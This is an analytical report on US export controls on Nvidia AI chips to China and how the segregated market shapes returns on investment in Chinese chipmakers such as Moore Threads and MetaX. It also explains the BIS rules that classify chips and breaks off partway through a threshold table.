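# Export controls on AI chips and the separate Chinese market that domestic chipmakers depend on

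## Why Chinese chip investment depends on limits to Nvidia supply

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the accelerators that most developers prefer. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, and exporters need a licence for any chip or use the rules cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. The Chinese government also decides, often informally, whether Chinese companies may buy foreign chips.

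Domestic AI chips sell in volume in China because Nvidia's better chips need approval and mostly do not get it. Much of the case for investing in Chinese chipmakers assumes that this will continue. A Chinese cloud company that could freely order Nvidia's current products would have little commercial reason to wait for a slower domestic chip. Its maker would have to cut the price or lose the order, and investors would earn less on the design. The Chinese market is segregated to the extent that buyers cannot meet extra demand with legally supplied Nvidia chips, and this segregation has never been complete.

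### Who makes the chips, and why buyers prefer Nvidia

Most chip companies design processors and pay a foundry to manufacture them. Nvidia uses TSMC, in Taiwan. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, relies on SMIC, a state-backed Chinese foundry, to make its Ascend AI chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Huawei as China's biggest AI chip developer. Other Chinese designers include Cambricon, which specialises in AI processors, and Moore Threads and MetaX, two younger companies that design graphics processors. The internet group Alibaba buys Nvidia chips and also makes substitutes through its subsidiary T-Head. It will increasingly train its own models on T-Head's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The other large buyers of Nvidia chips are Tencent and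 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, followed by start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

The most obvious reason to prefer Nvidia is performance. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and judges that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, still trails the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking many chips into one system. In the Straits Times article *Jensen Huang is back*, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research says Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 can rival a comparable Nvidia system on some measures. However, it costs about $8 million and uses more of a scarce supply of chips.

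Memory is another reason. An AI chip can work only as fast as it receives data from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the processor. The US has barred sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Huawei put Chinese-made memory into only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

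Developers have built much of the world's AI software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retest its code. DeepSeek is now moving its software libraries to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Of 22 notable AI models developed solely in China by 2025, companies had trained only two on Chinese chips, according to figures in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

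Huawei also competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) notes that these companies would rather not depend on a competitor for their chips. They would still have this concern if Huawei's Ascend chips improved.

### The American reason for the controls

The US government restricts chip exports on national security grounds. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the October 2022 ban aimed to give the United States the largest possible advantage in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. Training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users) both take very large numbers of chips, so a country short of chips can do less of each. Military use is also a concern, and Brookings cites reports that institutions linked to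 China's armed forces still try to obtain Nvidia processors.

The United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no AI chips were exported or smuggled to China, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Expansión. The institute calculated in December 2025 that unrestricted sales of the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory, would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because the result depends on how many chips Chinese companies would buy and how far developers move to low-precision arithmetic.

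Both governments have changed their positions several times. Brookings gives the dates of most of these changes up to June 2026. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) covers the Chinese plan of that month, and *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) covers the latest American guidance.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
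| October 2022 | US bans exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better | CFR |
| 2023 | US extends the ban to close technical gaps | Brookings |
| December 2024 | US bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China | 80,000 Hours |
| January 2025 | Biden administration proposes a "diffusion rule" limiting chip exports to most countries | Brookings |
| April 2025 | Commerce Department blocks the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit the earlier limits | Brookings |
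| May 2025 | Commerce Department withdraws the diffusion rule | Brookings |
| July 2025 | Commerce Department says it will license the H20 | Brookings |
| After July 2025 | Chinese authorities tell AI companies not to buy the H20 | Brookings |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may export the H200 to China | Brookings |
| January 2026 | US approves H200 sales; Beijing tells AI companies to hold off | 80,000 Hours |
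| June 2026 | Beijing drafts a $295 billion data-centre plan with 80 per cent domestic chips | James |
| By mid-June 2026 | Commerce Department says Chinese companies' sites abroad also need licences | Brookings |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS issues a rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese clients | The Straits Times |
| 19 November 2026 | The data-centre rule takes effect | The Straits Times |
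| 1 December 2026 | BIS gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission | Lin |

### Four conditions

The assumption behind the investment case breaks down into four conditions:

1. Washington keeps refusing or limiting sales of Nvidia's better chips to Chinese buyers.
2. Beijing keeps refusing or limiting purchases of them.
3. Leakage stays small. Leakage is all the Nvidia computing power that reaches Chinese users despite the two approval systems, chiefly through smuggling and through remote access, which means using chips in another company's data centre over a network.
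4. Domestic makers can produce enough chips to meet the demand left to them.

Either Washington or Beijing can block a legal sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Asia Times reported that Chinese authorities asked the big technology firms to consider domestic chips first, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold a single H200 in China. Investors in Chinese chipmakers therefore face the risk of a policy change in Beijing as well as in Washington.

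Brookings expects Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips to last because Chinese officials watched Washington permit the H20, ban it and permit it again, and no longer regard American chip companies as reliable suppliers. That is a reasonable reading of their motives, but the refusal has not been uniform. Tom's Hardware, in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, reports that Beijing made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Straits Times adds that Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Because those chips are already nearby, they could reach buyers soon after officials let them in.

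Leakage can grow even while Beijing and Washington both keep refusing to approve sales. Closing the market to Nvidia creates demand for domestic chips, but production is limited. A Maybank strategist told The Straits Times that SMIC already runs at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

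While that shortage lasts, leakage probably takes few sales from the domestic makers, because a company that already sells everything it can make does not lose an order when ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The makers lose sales later, when their factories catch up with demand and customers can use Nvidia chips instead. A long shortage also gives Beijing a reason to relax its own limits on Nvidia chips, since the wait delays Chinese AI companies' models.

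### Nvidia's share of chip sales

In 2024 the Chinese market was barely separate from the global one. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), suppliers legally delivered about one million Nvidia processors to China that year, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Nvidia therefore had roughly five-sixths of the combined total. Unit counts are a rough measure of computing power, because hundreds of thousands of the Nvidia chips were H20s, designed to stay within American export limits.

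In 2025 Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Beijing then discouraged its purchase. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market that year, according to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times. Domestic makers had at most the other 45 per cent, since that share also includes any other foreign suppliers.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China within the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, whose count excludes smuggled and rented chips. Chinese firms still bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. These are gaming and design products that fall just under the export limits. Brookings's June estimate that the American share was "exactly zero" is therefore too low, though it is much closer to the truth for data-centre accelerators. Nvidia has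 confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China, and its latest quarterly forecast assumes no data-centre revenue from the country.

### Where Chinese computing power comes from

Sales figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies use without buying them legally. The most widely reported estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power comes from remote access and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. That leaves about 54 per cent for Chinese-made chips and legal imports.

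The Institute's total combines chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report, gives a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026, of which about one million were rented. One H100-equivalent is the calculating speed of one Nvidia H100. Smuggled chips are the hardest to observe. For 2026 the Institute assumed that smugglers would take 4 per cent of the chips that American companies planned to produce, or about 276,000, Expansión reports. If the 22 per cent was calculated the same way, it also depends on an assumed share of American output and could be much too high or too low.

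Other estimates vary in what they include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, covers much the same categories as the Institute. ChinaTalk revised its model in November for *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Hutong Research estimated only the overseas part, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to estimate only smuggling.

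| Estimate | Total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | about 24% | about 22% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) | over a third | included in total |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million (implied) | about a fifth | – |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | – | about 30% | – |
| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | about 2 million (implied) | – | about a third |

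Estimates of the rented share of computing power range from a fifth to over a third, but the estimated amounts are similar. The Institute estimates about one million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk estimated roughly 1.2 million in November. ChinaTalk's April figure, over a third of 2.8 million, also comes to about one million. Its percentage fell between April and November mainly because its estimate of computing power that isn't rented grew. Hutong's 30 per cent is a share of the computing power available to Chinese firms. If that total excludes state and university computing centres, it is smaller than the Institute's national total, so the same rented chips make up a larger share.

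The rented share also depends on what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's estimate rises from a fifth to a third when it counts only the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones. Measuring in H100-equivalents also somewhat overstates the performance of domestic chips, because it counts calculating speed but ignores memory and software, where Chinese makers are weakest.

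Once rented chips are excluded, the Institute and Epoch AI give similar estimates of smuggled chips' share of the computing power inside China. The Institute's figure rises from 22 per cent to about 29 per cent, and Epoch AI's is a third. This agreement does not make either estimate much more certain, because Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

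Leakage was substantial in 2026 on any of these estimates. Legal sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips had almost stopped, but Chinese companies still got close to half of their computing power through the two channels that the approval systems did not close. The Institute expected rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, nearly a third of a projected total of 8.8 million. It made that projection before the November rule, which requires foreign data centres to have an American licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a small cluster's worth of computing power.

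## How protected demand changes the return on a chip investment

A chip company spends most of its money before it sells anything. It pays engineers for several years to design a processor and write its software, and it gets that money back only if enough chips sell for more than each one costs to make. Limits on Nvidia's sales can help a domestic maker charge more and sell more. How much they help depends on how long the limits last and how many chips Chinese factories can make in the meantime.

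### Costs that come before sales

Moore Threads spent 1.36 billion yuan on research and development in 2024 on revenue of 438 million yuan, according to a letter from CITIC Securities (2025), the investment bank that vouched for the company in its share listing. From the start of 2022 to the middle of 2025, Moore Threads spent about 4.4 billion yuan on research and lost about 5.5 billion. Designing a chip costs much the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a company with few customers has to recover the cost from few chips.

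Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, cite TSMC figures for the cost of building and equipping a leading-edge plant, which was under $1 billion until 2000, was roughly $5 billion during the 2010s, and has since passed $10 billion. A designer such as Moore Threads does not build the plant, but the foundry has to recover the cost from its customers.

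A foundry's cost per working chip falls as it makes more chips. Early production runs contain many faulty chips, but engineers gradually find the causes and a larger share of the chips work. Economists call this learning by doing. A company that loses early orders therefore has high unit costs for longer, which makes the next order harder to win.

### The infant-industry argument

These cost patterns are the basis of the infant-industry argument, an old case for protecting new industries from imports. A new producer cannot match an established foreign one whose costs have already fallen with experience. If the government limits imports for some years, local buyers have to use the local product. The local producer gains experience, its costs fall, and eventually it can compete without help.

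Economists usually judge the argument for protection by two tests, named after John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. Mill's test requires protection to be temporary, so the industry must eventually survive open competition. Bastable's test requires the later gains to exceed the cost of the protection. Buyers bear most of that cost because they pay more for a weaker product or go without.

An industry that passes both tests may still not need protection. If a chipmaker will eventually earn enough to cover its early losses, private investors already have a reason to fund them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about subsidies, which are redundant when a firm captures all the benefits of its own learning and the market has no other failures. The case for support is stronger when experience spreads to other firms,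 because the first firm's investors cannot collect those gains, or when a country fears losing its supply.

China has had good reason for that fear since 2022. A government worried about supply may keep protecting an industry that fails both tests. That would suit investors who need the protection to last, but it would also ease the pressure on chipmakers to catch up. The usual argument also assumes that the government protecting the industry decides when to stop. In this case, much of the protection comes from US export controls, which Washington can lift whether or not Chinese companies are ready.

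The industry's history gives the argument some support. Goldberg and colleagues found that every successful latecomer to chipmaking used aggressive industrial policy early on. But they also found that no country outside the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which export controls restrict.

### The price ceiling

When Chinese buyers can choose Nvidia, its price limits what a domestic maker can charge. The price ceiling is the most a buyer will pay for the domestic chip:

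**Price ceiling = (relative performance × Nvidia's price) − cost of moving software − cost of extra power**

Relative performance is the share of the Nvidia chip's work that the domestic chip can do. The buyer subtracts the cost of moving its code from CUDA and of the extra electricity that a less efficient chip uses over its life.

In an example with invented numbers, an Nvidia chip costs 200,000 yuan, a domestic chip does 60 per cent of its work, and moving software to the domestic chip costs 30,000 yuan per chip. Ignoring extra power, the buyer does better with Nvidia if the domestic chip costs more than 90,000 yuan, which is 60 per cent of 200,000 less the 30,000 for software.

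The ceiling on the domestic chip's price can fall even if the chip doesn't change. Suppose Nvidia brings out a new chip that does one and a half times as much work for the same 200,000 yuan. The domestic chip now does 40 per cent as much work as Nvidia's, and its ceiling drops to 50,000 yuan. If the domestic chip costs 60,000 yuan to make, the company loses money on every sale. Nvidia used to take more than two years between generations and now takes one, according to CITIC's letter, so a domestic maker in an open market would often see its ceiling fall.

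Better software can raise the most the maker can charge. In the example, if the cost of moving software fell from 30,000 to 10,000 yuan, the maximum price would rise by 20,000 yuan. CITIC expects new platforms that work with existing CUDA code to grow quickly and gain market share.

Without legal Nvidia sales, the domestic maker's price still has a ceiling, because buyers may find smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. If smugglers asked 250,000 yuan for the Nvidia chip, the domestic maker could charge up to 120,000 yuan, the price the example uses for the segregated market.

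Other Chinese chipmakers can also hold the price down. Zhuo and Tiew model how foundries bid for orders, and the same logic applies to chips. A sole bidder charges as much as the buyer will pay. When several foundries bid, the winner charges just above the next-best bidder's costs. CITIC's letter warns that state support is drawing large amounts of capital and talent into Chinese graphics processors. If several companies end up with similar chips and spare factory capacity, they will compete with each other even if Nvidia never returns.

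### When the investment pays

An investor does not know in advance how long the market will stay segregated. The investment makes sense if the expected profit, averaged over segregated and open years, at least repays the fixed cost:

**years of sales × [S × yearly profit when segregated + (1 − S) × yearly profit when open] ≥ fixed cost**

S is the share of years in which the investor expects the market to be segregated. In the invented example, the company spends 16 billion yuan designing a chip, then sells it for four years. Each chip costs 60,000 yuan to make. The company sells 50,000 chips a year in an open market and 100,000 in a segregated one, if factories can make that many. The example does not discount later profits.

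| Invented example | Open market | Segregated market | Segregated market, factories limited to 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip (yuan) | 90,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Profit on each chip (yuan) | 30,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips sold in a year | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Profit in a year (yuan) | 1.5 billion | 6 billion | 3 billion |
| Profit over four years (yuan) | 6 billion | 24 billion | 12 billion |
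| After the fixed cost of 16 billion (yuan) | −10 billion | +8 billion | −4 billion |

Without the factory limit, the company needs to earn an average of 4 billion yuan a year. It does so if the market is segregated in about 56 per cent of years. Two segregated years out of four would leave it 1 billion yuan short, but three would give it a comfortable profit.

The example favours the investor in at least two ways. It counts later profits at full value, and discounting them at 10 per cent a year raises the break-even share from 56 to about 79 per cent. It also assumes four years of sales, which may be too many. According to CITIC's letter, demand for AI training has shortened the life of a data-centre graphics processor to 12 to 24 months. A company that could sell its chip for only two years would earn 12 billion yuan in a fully segregated market, less than the 16 billion it invested.

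Domestic competition could reduce the return just as much. If a rival with an equally good chip and spare capacity had a unit cost of 70,000 yuan, it could push the price down to about that level. The company would then earn 4 billion yuan over four years, less than in the open market with Nvidia as its only competitor. A separate market is therefore not enough to make the investment profitable.

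The example also shows that an investor's profit is not enough to justify infant-industry protection. In the segregated market, a buyer spends 150,000 yuan per chip, including the software work, on computing that Nvidia would provide for 120,000. Over four years and 400,000 chips, buyers spend 12 billion yuan more than they would have with Nvidia. The chipmaker gains 8 billion after covering its fixed cost, so the country is 4 billion worse off. Protection passes Bastable's test only if later gains are worth more than that loss.

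### When factories limit output

In the last column of the table, buyers want 100,000 chips a year but factories can make only 50,000. A later section covers the actual limits on Chinese production. Even if the market stays segregated permanently, the company then earns 12 billion yuan, which is too little to break even. To do so, it would have to charge 140,000 yuan per chip. A buyer would pay that only if the Nvidia chip cost it more than about 283,000 yuan, for example because smugglers charged a large premium.

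The limit on domestic supply also means that the domestic maker would not lose sales as soon as Nvidia chips return. Buyers in the example want 50,000 more domestic chips each year than they can get. Nvidia's chip does more work, so about 30,000 Nvidia chips a year would meet that demand. The domestic maker loses sales only if imports exceed that number.

Its price would probably start to fall much sooner. Fewer buyers are competing for each domestic chip, and those who expect to get an Nvidia chip will not pay 120,000 yuan for something worth 90,000 to them. If the price falls to 90,000, the company's profit over four years halves, from 12 billion yuan to 6 billion, even though it has lost no orders. When factories are full, imports lower prices before they lower sales, so an investor who watches only shipments and order books would miss the first sign of trouble. Fixed-price contracts could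 delay the fall, but only until buyers renew them.

Full factories also weaken the infant-industry argument, which holds that protection speeds up learning by giving local makers more to produce. A maker that already sells everything it can produce can respond to Nvidia's exit only by charging more. The country then gains experience faster only if the extra profit pays for more factories.

### How quickly costs fall with experience

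Goldberg and colleagues estimated how quickly foundries' costs fall with experience, using 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. The responses cover about a fifth of the wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) that foundries made for chip designers. The economists could see prices but not costs, so they inferred costs with a model that allows for wages, chip quality and competition. In the model, unit cost is proportional to experience raised to the power of −0.36, so each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by about 22 per cent.

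The result depends heavily on what counts as experience:

| Experience that counts | Fall in unit cost for each doubling |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 27.9%) |

The economists prefer the highest estimate, which counts a wafer made abroad as about a seventh as much experience as one the foundry makes itself. Foreign experience still matters a great deal because the rest of the world makes far more wafers than any one foundry. Chinese foundries entered the market at lower prices than the leaders in Taiwan and Japan had charged, and their prices then fell slowly. In the model, knowledge from abroad explains part of the low starting price. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this knowledge came through equipment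 suppliers, shared customers, licences and engineers who changed jobs.

Export controls obstruct several of these routes. A Chinese foundry starting on an advanced process today probably begins with less knowledge from others, and so with higher costs, than the 2004–2019 record suggests. The survey data also identify each foundry only by country and leave out memory chips, a large part of what an AI accelerator needs.

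Even fast learning would not make the company in the invented example ready for an open market. Suppose protection lets it sell 400,000 chips over four years instead of 200,000, and this doubles its experience. If doubling experience cuts unit cost by 22 per cent, the cost falls from 60,000 yuan to about 47,000. That is optimistic, because the 22 per cent estimate is for wafers, and an AI chip also needs memory and packaging. If Nvidia then returned, the company would earn about 8.7 billion yuan over the next four years, but another design would cost 16 billion. To break even at the same volume, its next chip would have to do about 78 per cent of the work of Nvidia's, up from 60, while Nvidia kept improving its own chips.

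### How Chinese firms responded to earlier controls

The best evidence that export controls can spur innovation in China comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security drafted the rule with 77 product categories but dropped 18 before it took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped ones, before and after 2007.

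The rule cut imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent compared with the earlier average. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Affected firms then increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The rise in patenting lasted at least six years.

The evidence for an increase in research spending is weaker than the evidence for an increase in patents. When the economists matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, only the increase in patents was still statistically significant. BIS had also chosen which products to drop from the list partly based on whether China could buy them elsewhere, so firms that relied on the products still on the list may have had more need to innovate from the start.

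Most of these firms used the controlled goods, so they are more like Alibaba or Tencent than a chip designer. The study's domestic suppliers are a closer match for Moore Threads. Their patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 per cent, but from such a low base that this was about 0.07 more applications per firm. Their research spending and other patents did not change significantly.

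The patents and research spending do not show that the firms went on to make competitive products. A patent records a new idea, and research spending is a cost that the investor has to recover. Neither measures whether a chip matches Nvidia's performance or whether a foundry can make it cheaply and in large numbers, and the investment condition depends on both. Sales at the affected firms fell by 3.4 per cent compared with the others, and the study found no significant change in profits. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting gains in productivity.

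In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied four rounds of export controls on chips between June 2020 and November 2023. They used monthly trade data up to August 2024 to compare exports of restricted products to China with exports the rules did not affect. They estimate that American chip exports to China fell by about 21 per cent, though this is significant only at the 10 per cent level. They calculate that an export tax of about 4 per cent would have had the same effect.

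Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8 per cent. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so the fall probably includes some of the lost Nvidia supply. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66.2 per cent, or roughly $11.45 billion a year, so Chinese foundries could keep buying many of the machines they needed to expand.

Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of world chip production. The share rose sharply during 2023, which they link to factories that the government had supported for years. They also found that Chinese chip exports fell, which suggests that domestic customers bought the extra output. That fits the infant-industry argument, but the production figures combine advanced processors with older chips used in cars and appliances, and the American rules largely left those older chips alone. The figures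 therefore can't be used to tell whether China became better at making AI accelerators.

### What Moore Threads and MetaX told investors

Moore Threads and MetaX both applied in 2025 to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies that accepts loss-making applicants. Their documents present separation from foreign suppliers as a reason to invest. MetaX opens its draft prospectus (2025) by stating that China's computing infrastructure has long depended on overseas giants, and that geopolitical friction makes the need for domestic computing power urgent. In its letter for Moore Threads, CITIC attributes the move to domestic graphics processors to restrictive foreign policies and data security, and expects the domestic share of the market to rise markedly.

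The letter lists fifteen main risks. One is that Washington might further tighten its restrictions, which had already disrupted the company's supplies after it was put on a US trade blacklist in October 2023. Others include competition from Nvidia and a change in Chinese industrial policy. None covers the possibility that Washington eases its controls and lets Nvidia sell better chips in China. That is a serious omission for a company whose customers buy domestic chips partly because Nvidia's are unavailable. The letter is dated October 2025, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could export the H200 to China.

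MetaX may be less exposed to Nvidia's return than a company that sells mainly to the big internet groups. Its prospectus lists national public computing platforms and telecoms operators among its main customers, and its stated strategy begins with "policy-led". Such customers may prefer domestic chips even when Nvidia's are available, so the price ceiling matters less to them. But MetaX's business was still small, with a little over 25,000 graphics processors sold in total by the end of March 2025.

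The accounts of Moore Threads show the problem of fixed costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 70.71 per cent in 2024, according to a broker's note, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025). But that left only about 310 million yuan to set against 1.36 billion of research spending. The company needed to sell far more, which depended on suppliers as well as customers. Bamboo Works' *Moore Threads files for IPO* describes Chinese designers competing for limited advanced capacity at SMIC. CITIC's letter shows that Moore Threads' advance payments to suppliers rose from 48 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 1.13 billion in mid-2025.

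Regulators and investors were still enthusiastic. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast-Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) reported that the Shanghai exchange approved the listing less than three months after the application. Moore Threads aimed to raise 8 billion yuan. Its shares began trading on 5 December 2025 at an issue price of 114.28 yuan. Within five trading days they reached 941.08 yuan, valuing the company at more than 442 billion yuan, according to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes (2025). That was about 560 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. MetaX listed on 17 December.

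Moore Threads tried to calm the market by warning of substantial risks to anyone trading its shares, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Warns Stock Surge Won’t Last Forever* (2025). cnyes reported that the company said in its notice that its new generation of AI chips had not yet earned any revenue and that it expected to lose between 730 million and 1.168 billion yuan in 2025.

If investors would pay thirty times yearly profit for an established chipmaker, Moore Threads would need to earn roughly 15 billion yuan a year to justify its peak price. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of about 59 billion. CITIC's letter cites a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that the Chinese AI chip market will grow from 143 billion yuan in 2024 to 1.34 trillion in 2029. Moore Threads would need more than 4 per cent of the 2029 market, compared with about 0.3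 per cent in 2024. This is possible if the forecast is right and Nvidia stays out. If Nvidia returns, the market may grow just as fast, but domestic makers would have a smaller share and lower prices.

The company's results have since improved. In its unaudited report for the first quarter of 2026, Moore Threads (2026) gave revenue of 738 million yuan, up 155 per cent on a year earlier, and a net profit of 29 million. Without one-off items it would have lost 54 million. Its operations used 1.49 billion yuan in cash, about twice the quarter's revenue, so cash from its growing sales did not yet cover its operating spending.

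In August 2026 Moore Threads announced plans for a second listing, in Hong Kong. Caixin's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) links the plan to the heavy capital needs of Chinese chip designers as they compete for supplies. By then the shares had risen 420 per cent since their Shanghai debut, according to The Next Web's *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%* (2026). Unless the price falls before the sale, Hong Kong investors will pay several times what the first shareholders paid for the same business. To earn a similar return, they will need the Chinese market to stay closed to Nvidia for longer, or Moore Threads to catch up sooner.

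## How US rules decide which chips are controlled

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits how powerful an exported chip can be, where it can go, who can have it and what they can use it for, rather than barring Nvidia from China by name. An exporter who stays within all of these limits needs no licence, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit them. How much the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia's competition therefore depends partly on where BIS sets the limits and how good a chip Nvidia can build within them.

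The system began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and BIS has amended it many times since. An exporter now has to answer five questions about a shipment:

1. Do US rules cover the chip at all?
2. Which control category does its performance put it in?
3. Which country is it going to?
4. Who is the buyer, and where is the buyer's parent company?
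5. What will the buyer use it for?

### Whether US rules cover the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods in the United States and American-made goods anywhere. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States, so a rule limited to those two categories would not cover them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains when the regulations cover a foreign-made product outside the United States. They cover it if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, called the "de minimis" threshold, or if it meets a foreign direct product rule. These rules cover goods that a foreign company makes with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. If neither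 condition applies, the exporter does not have to meet the regulations' other licence requirements.

Almost every leading foundry uses American design software and machines, so the direct product rule for advanced computing covers nearly any powerful AI chip that TSMC makes. The rule applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the export control system in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

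A separate direct product rule depends on the customer rather than the chip's power. In October 2023 BIS added Moore Threads, another Chinese chip developer and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries need a licence to send chips to these companies. The legal power that keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China therefore also keeps Moore Threads from using TSMC.

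Companies that commented on the 2022 rules objected that this broad reach would drive foreign manufacturers to remove American technology from their products. BIS declined to narrow the rules but said it would watch for this. Removing American technology would be a slow and expensive way for TSMC to avoid the rules, since it has no comparable replacement for much of its American equipment. China's own foundries have a much stronger reason to replace American technology.

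### Measuring the chip

BIS gives each type of controlled product a classification number. 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain them. Without 4A090, an exporter could avoid the control by mounting the chip in a server. BIS also marks products of nine other types, such as encryption equipment, if they contain a chip this powerful.

The measure of power used to be "bits × TOPS", where TOPS stood for trillions of operations per second. Companies complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an operation. BIS accepted the point and in 2023 introduced total processing performance (TPP):

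**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in training or running an AI model. Data sheets count this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The result is therefore the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

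A chip usually runs faster on shorter numbers, so TPP adjusts for their length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 either way. If the scores for different lengths differ, the exporter must use the highest. The calculation excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

Performance density relates this power to the size of the chip:

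**Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon, in square millimetres**

Only silicon made with advanced processes, which use non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of 3A090, including its thresholds. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes made in November 2026 includes no changes to those thresholds.

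| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
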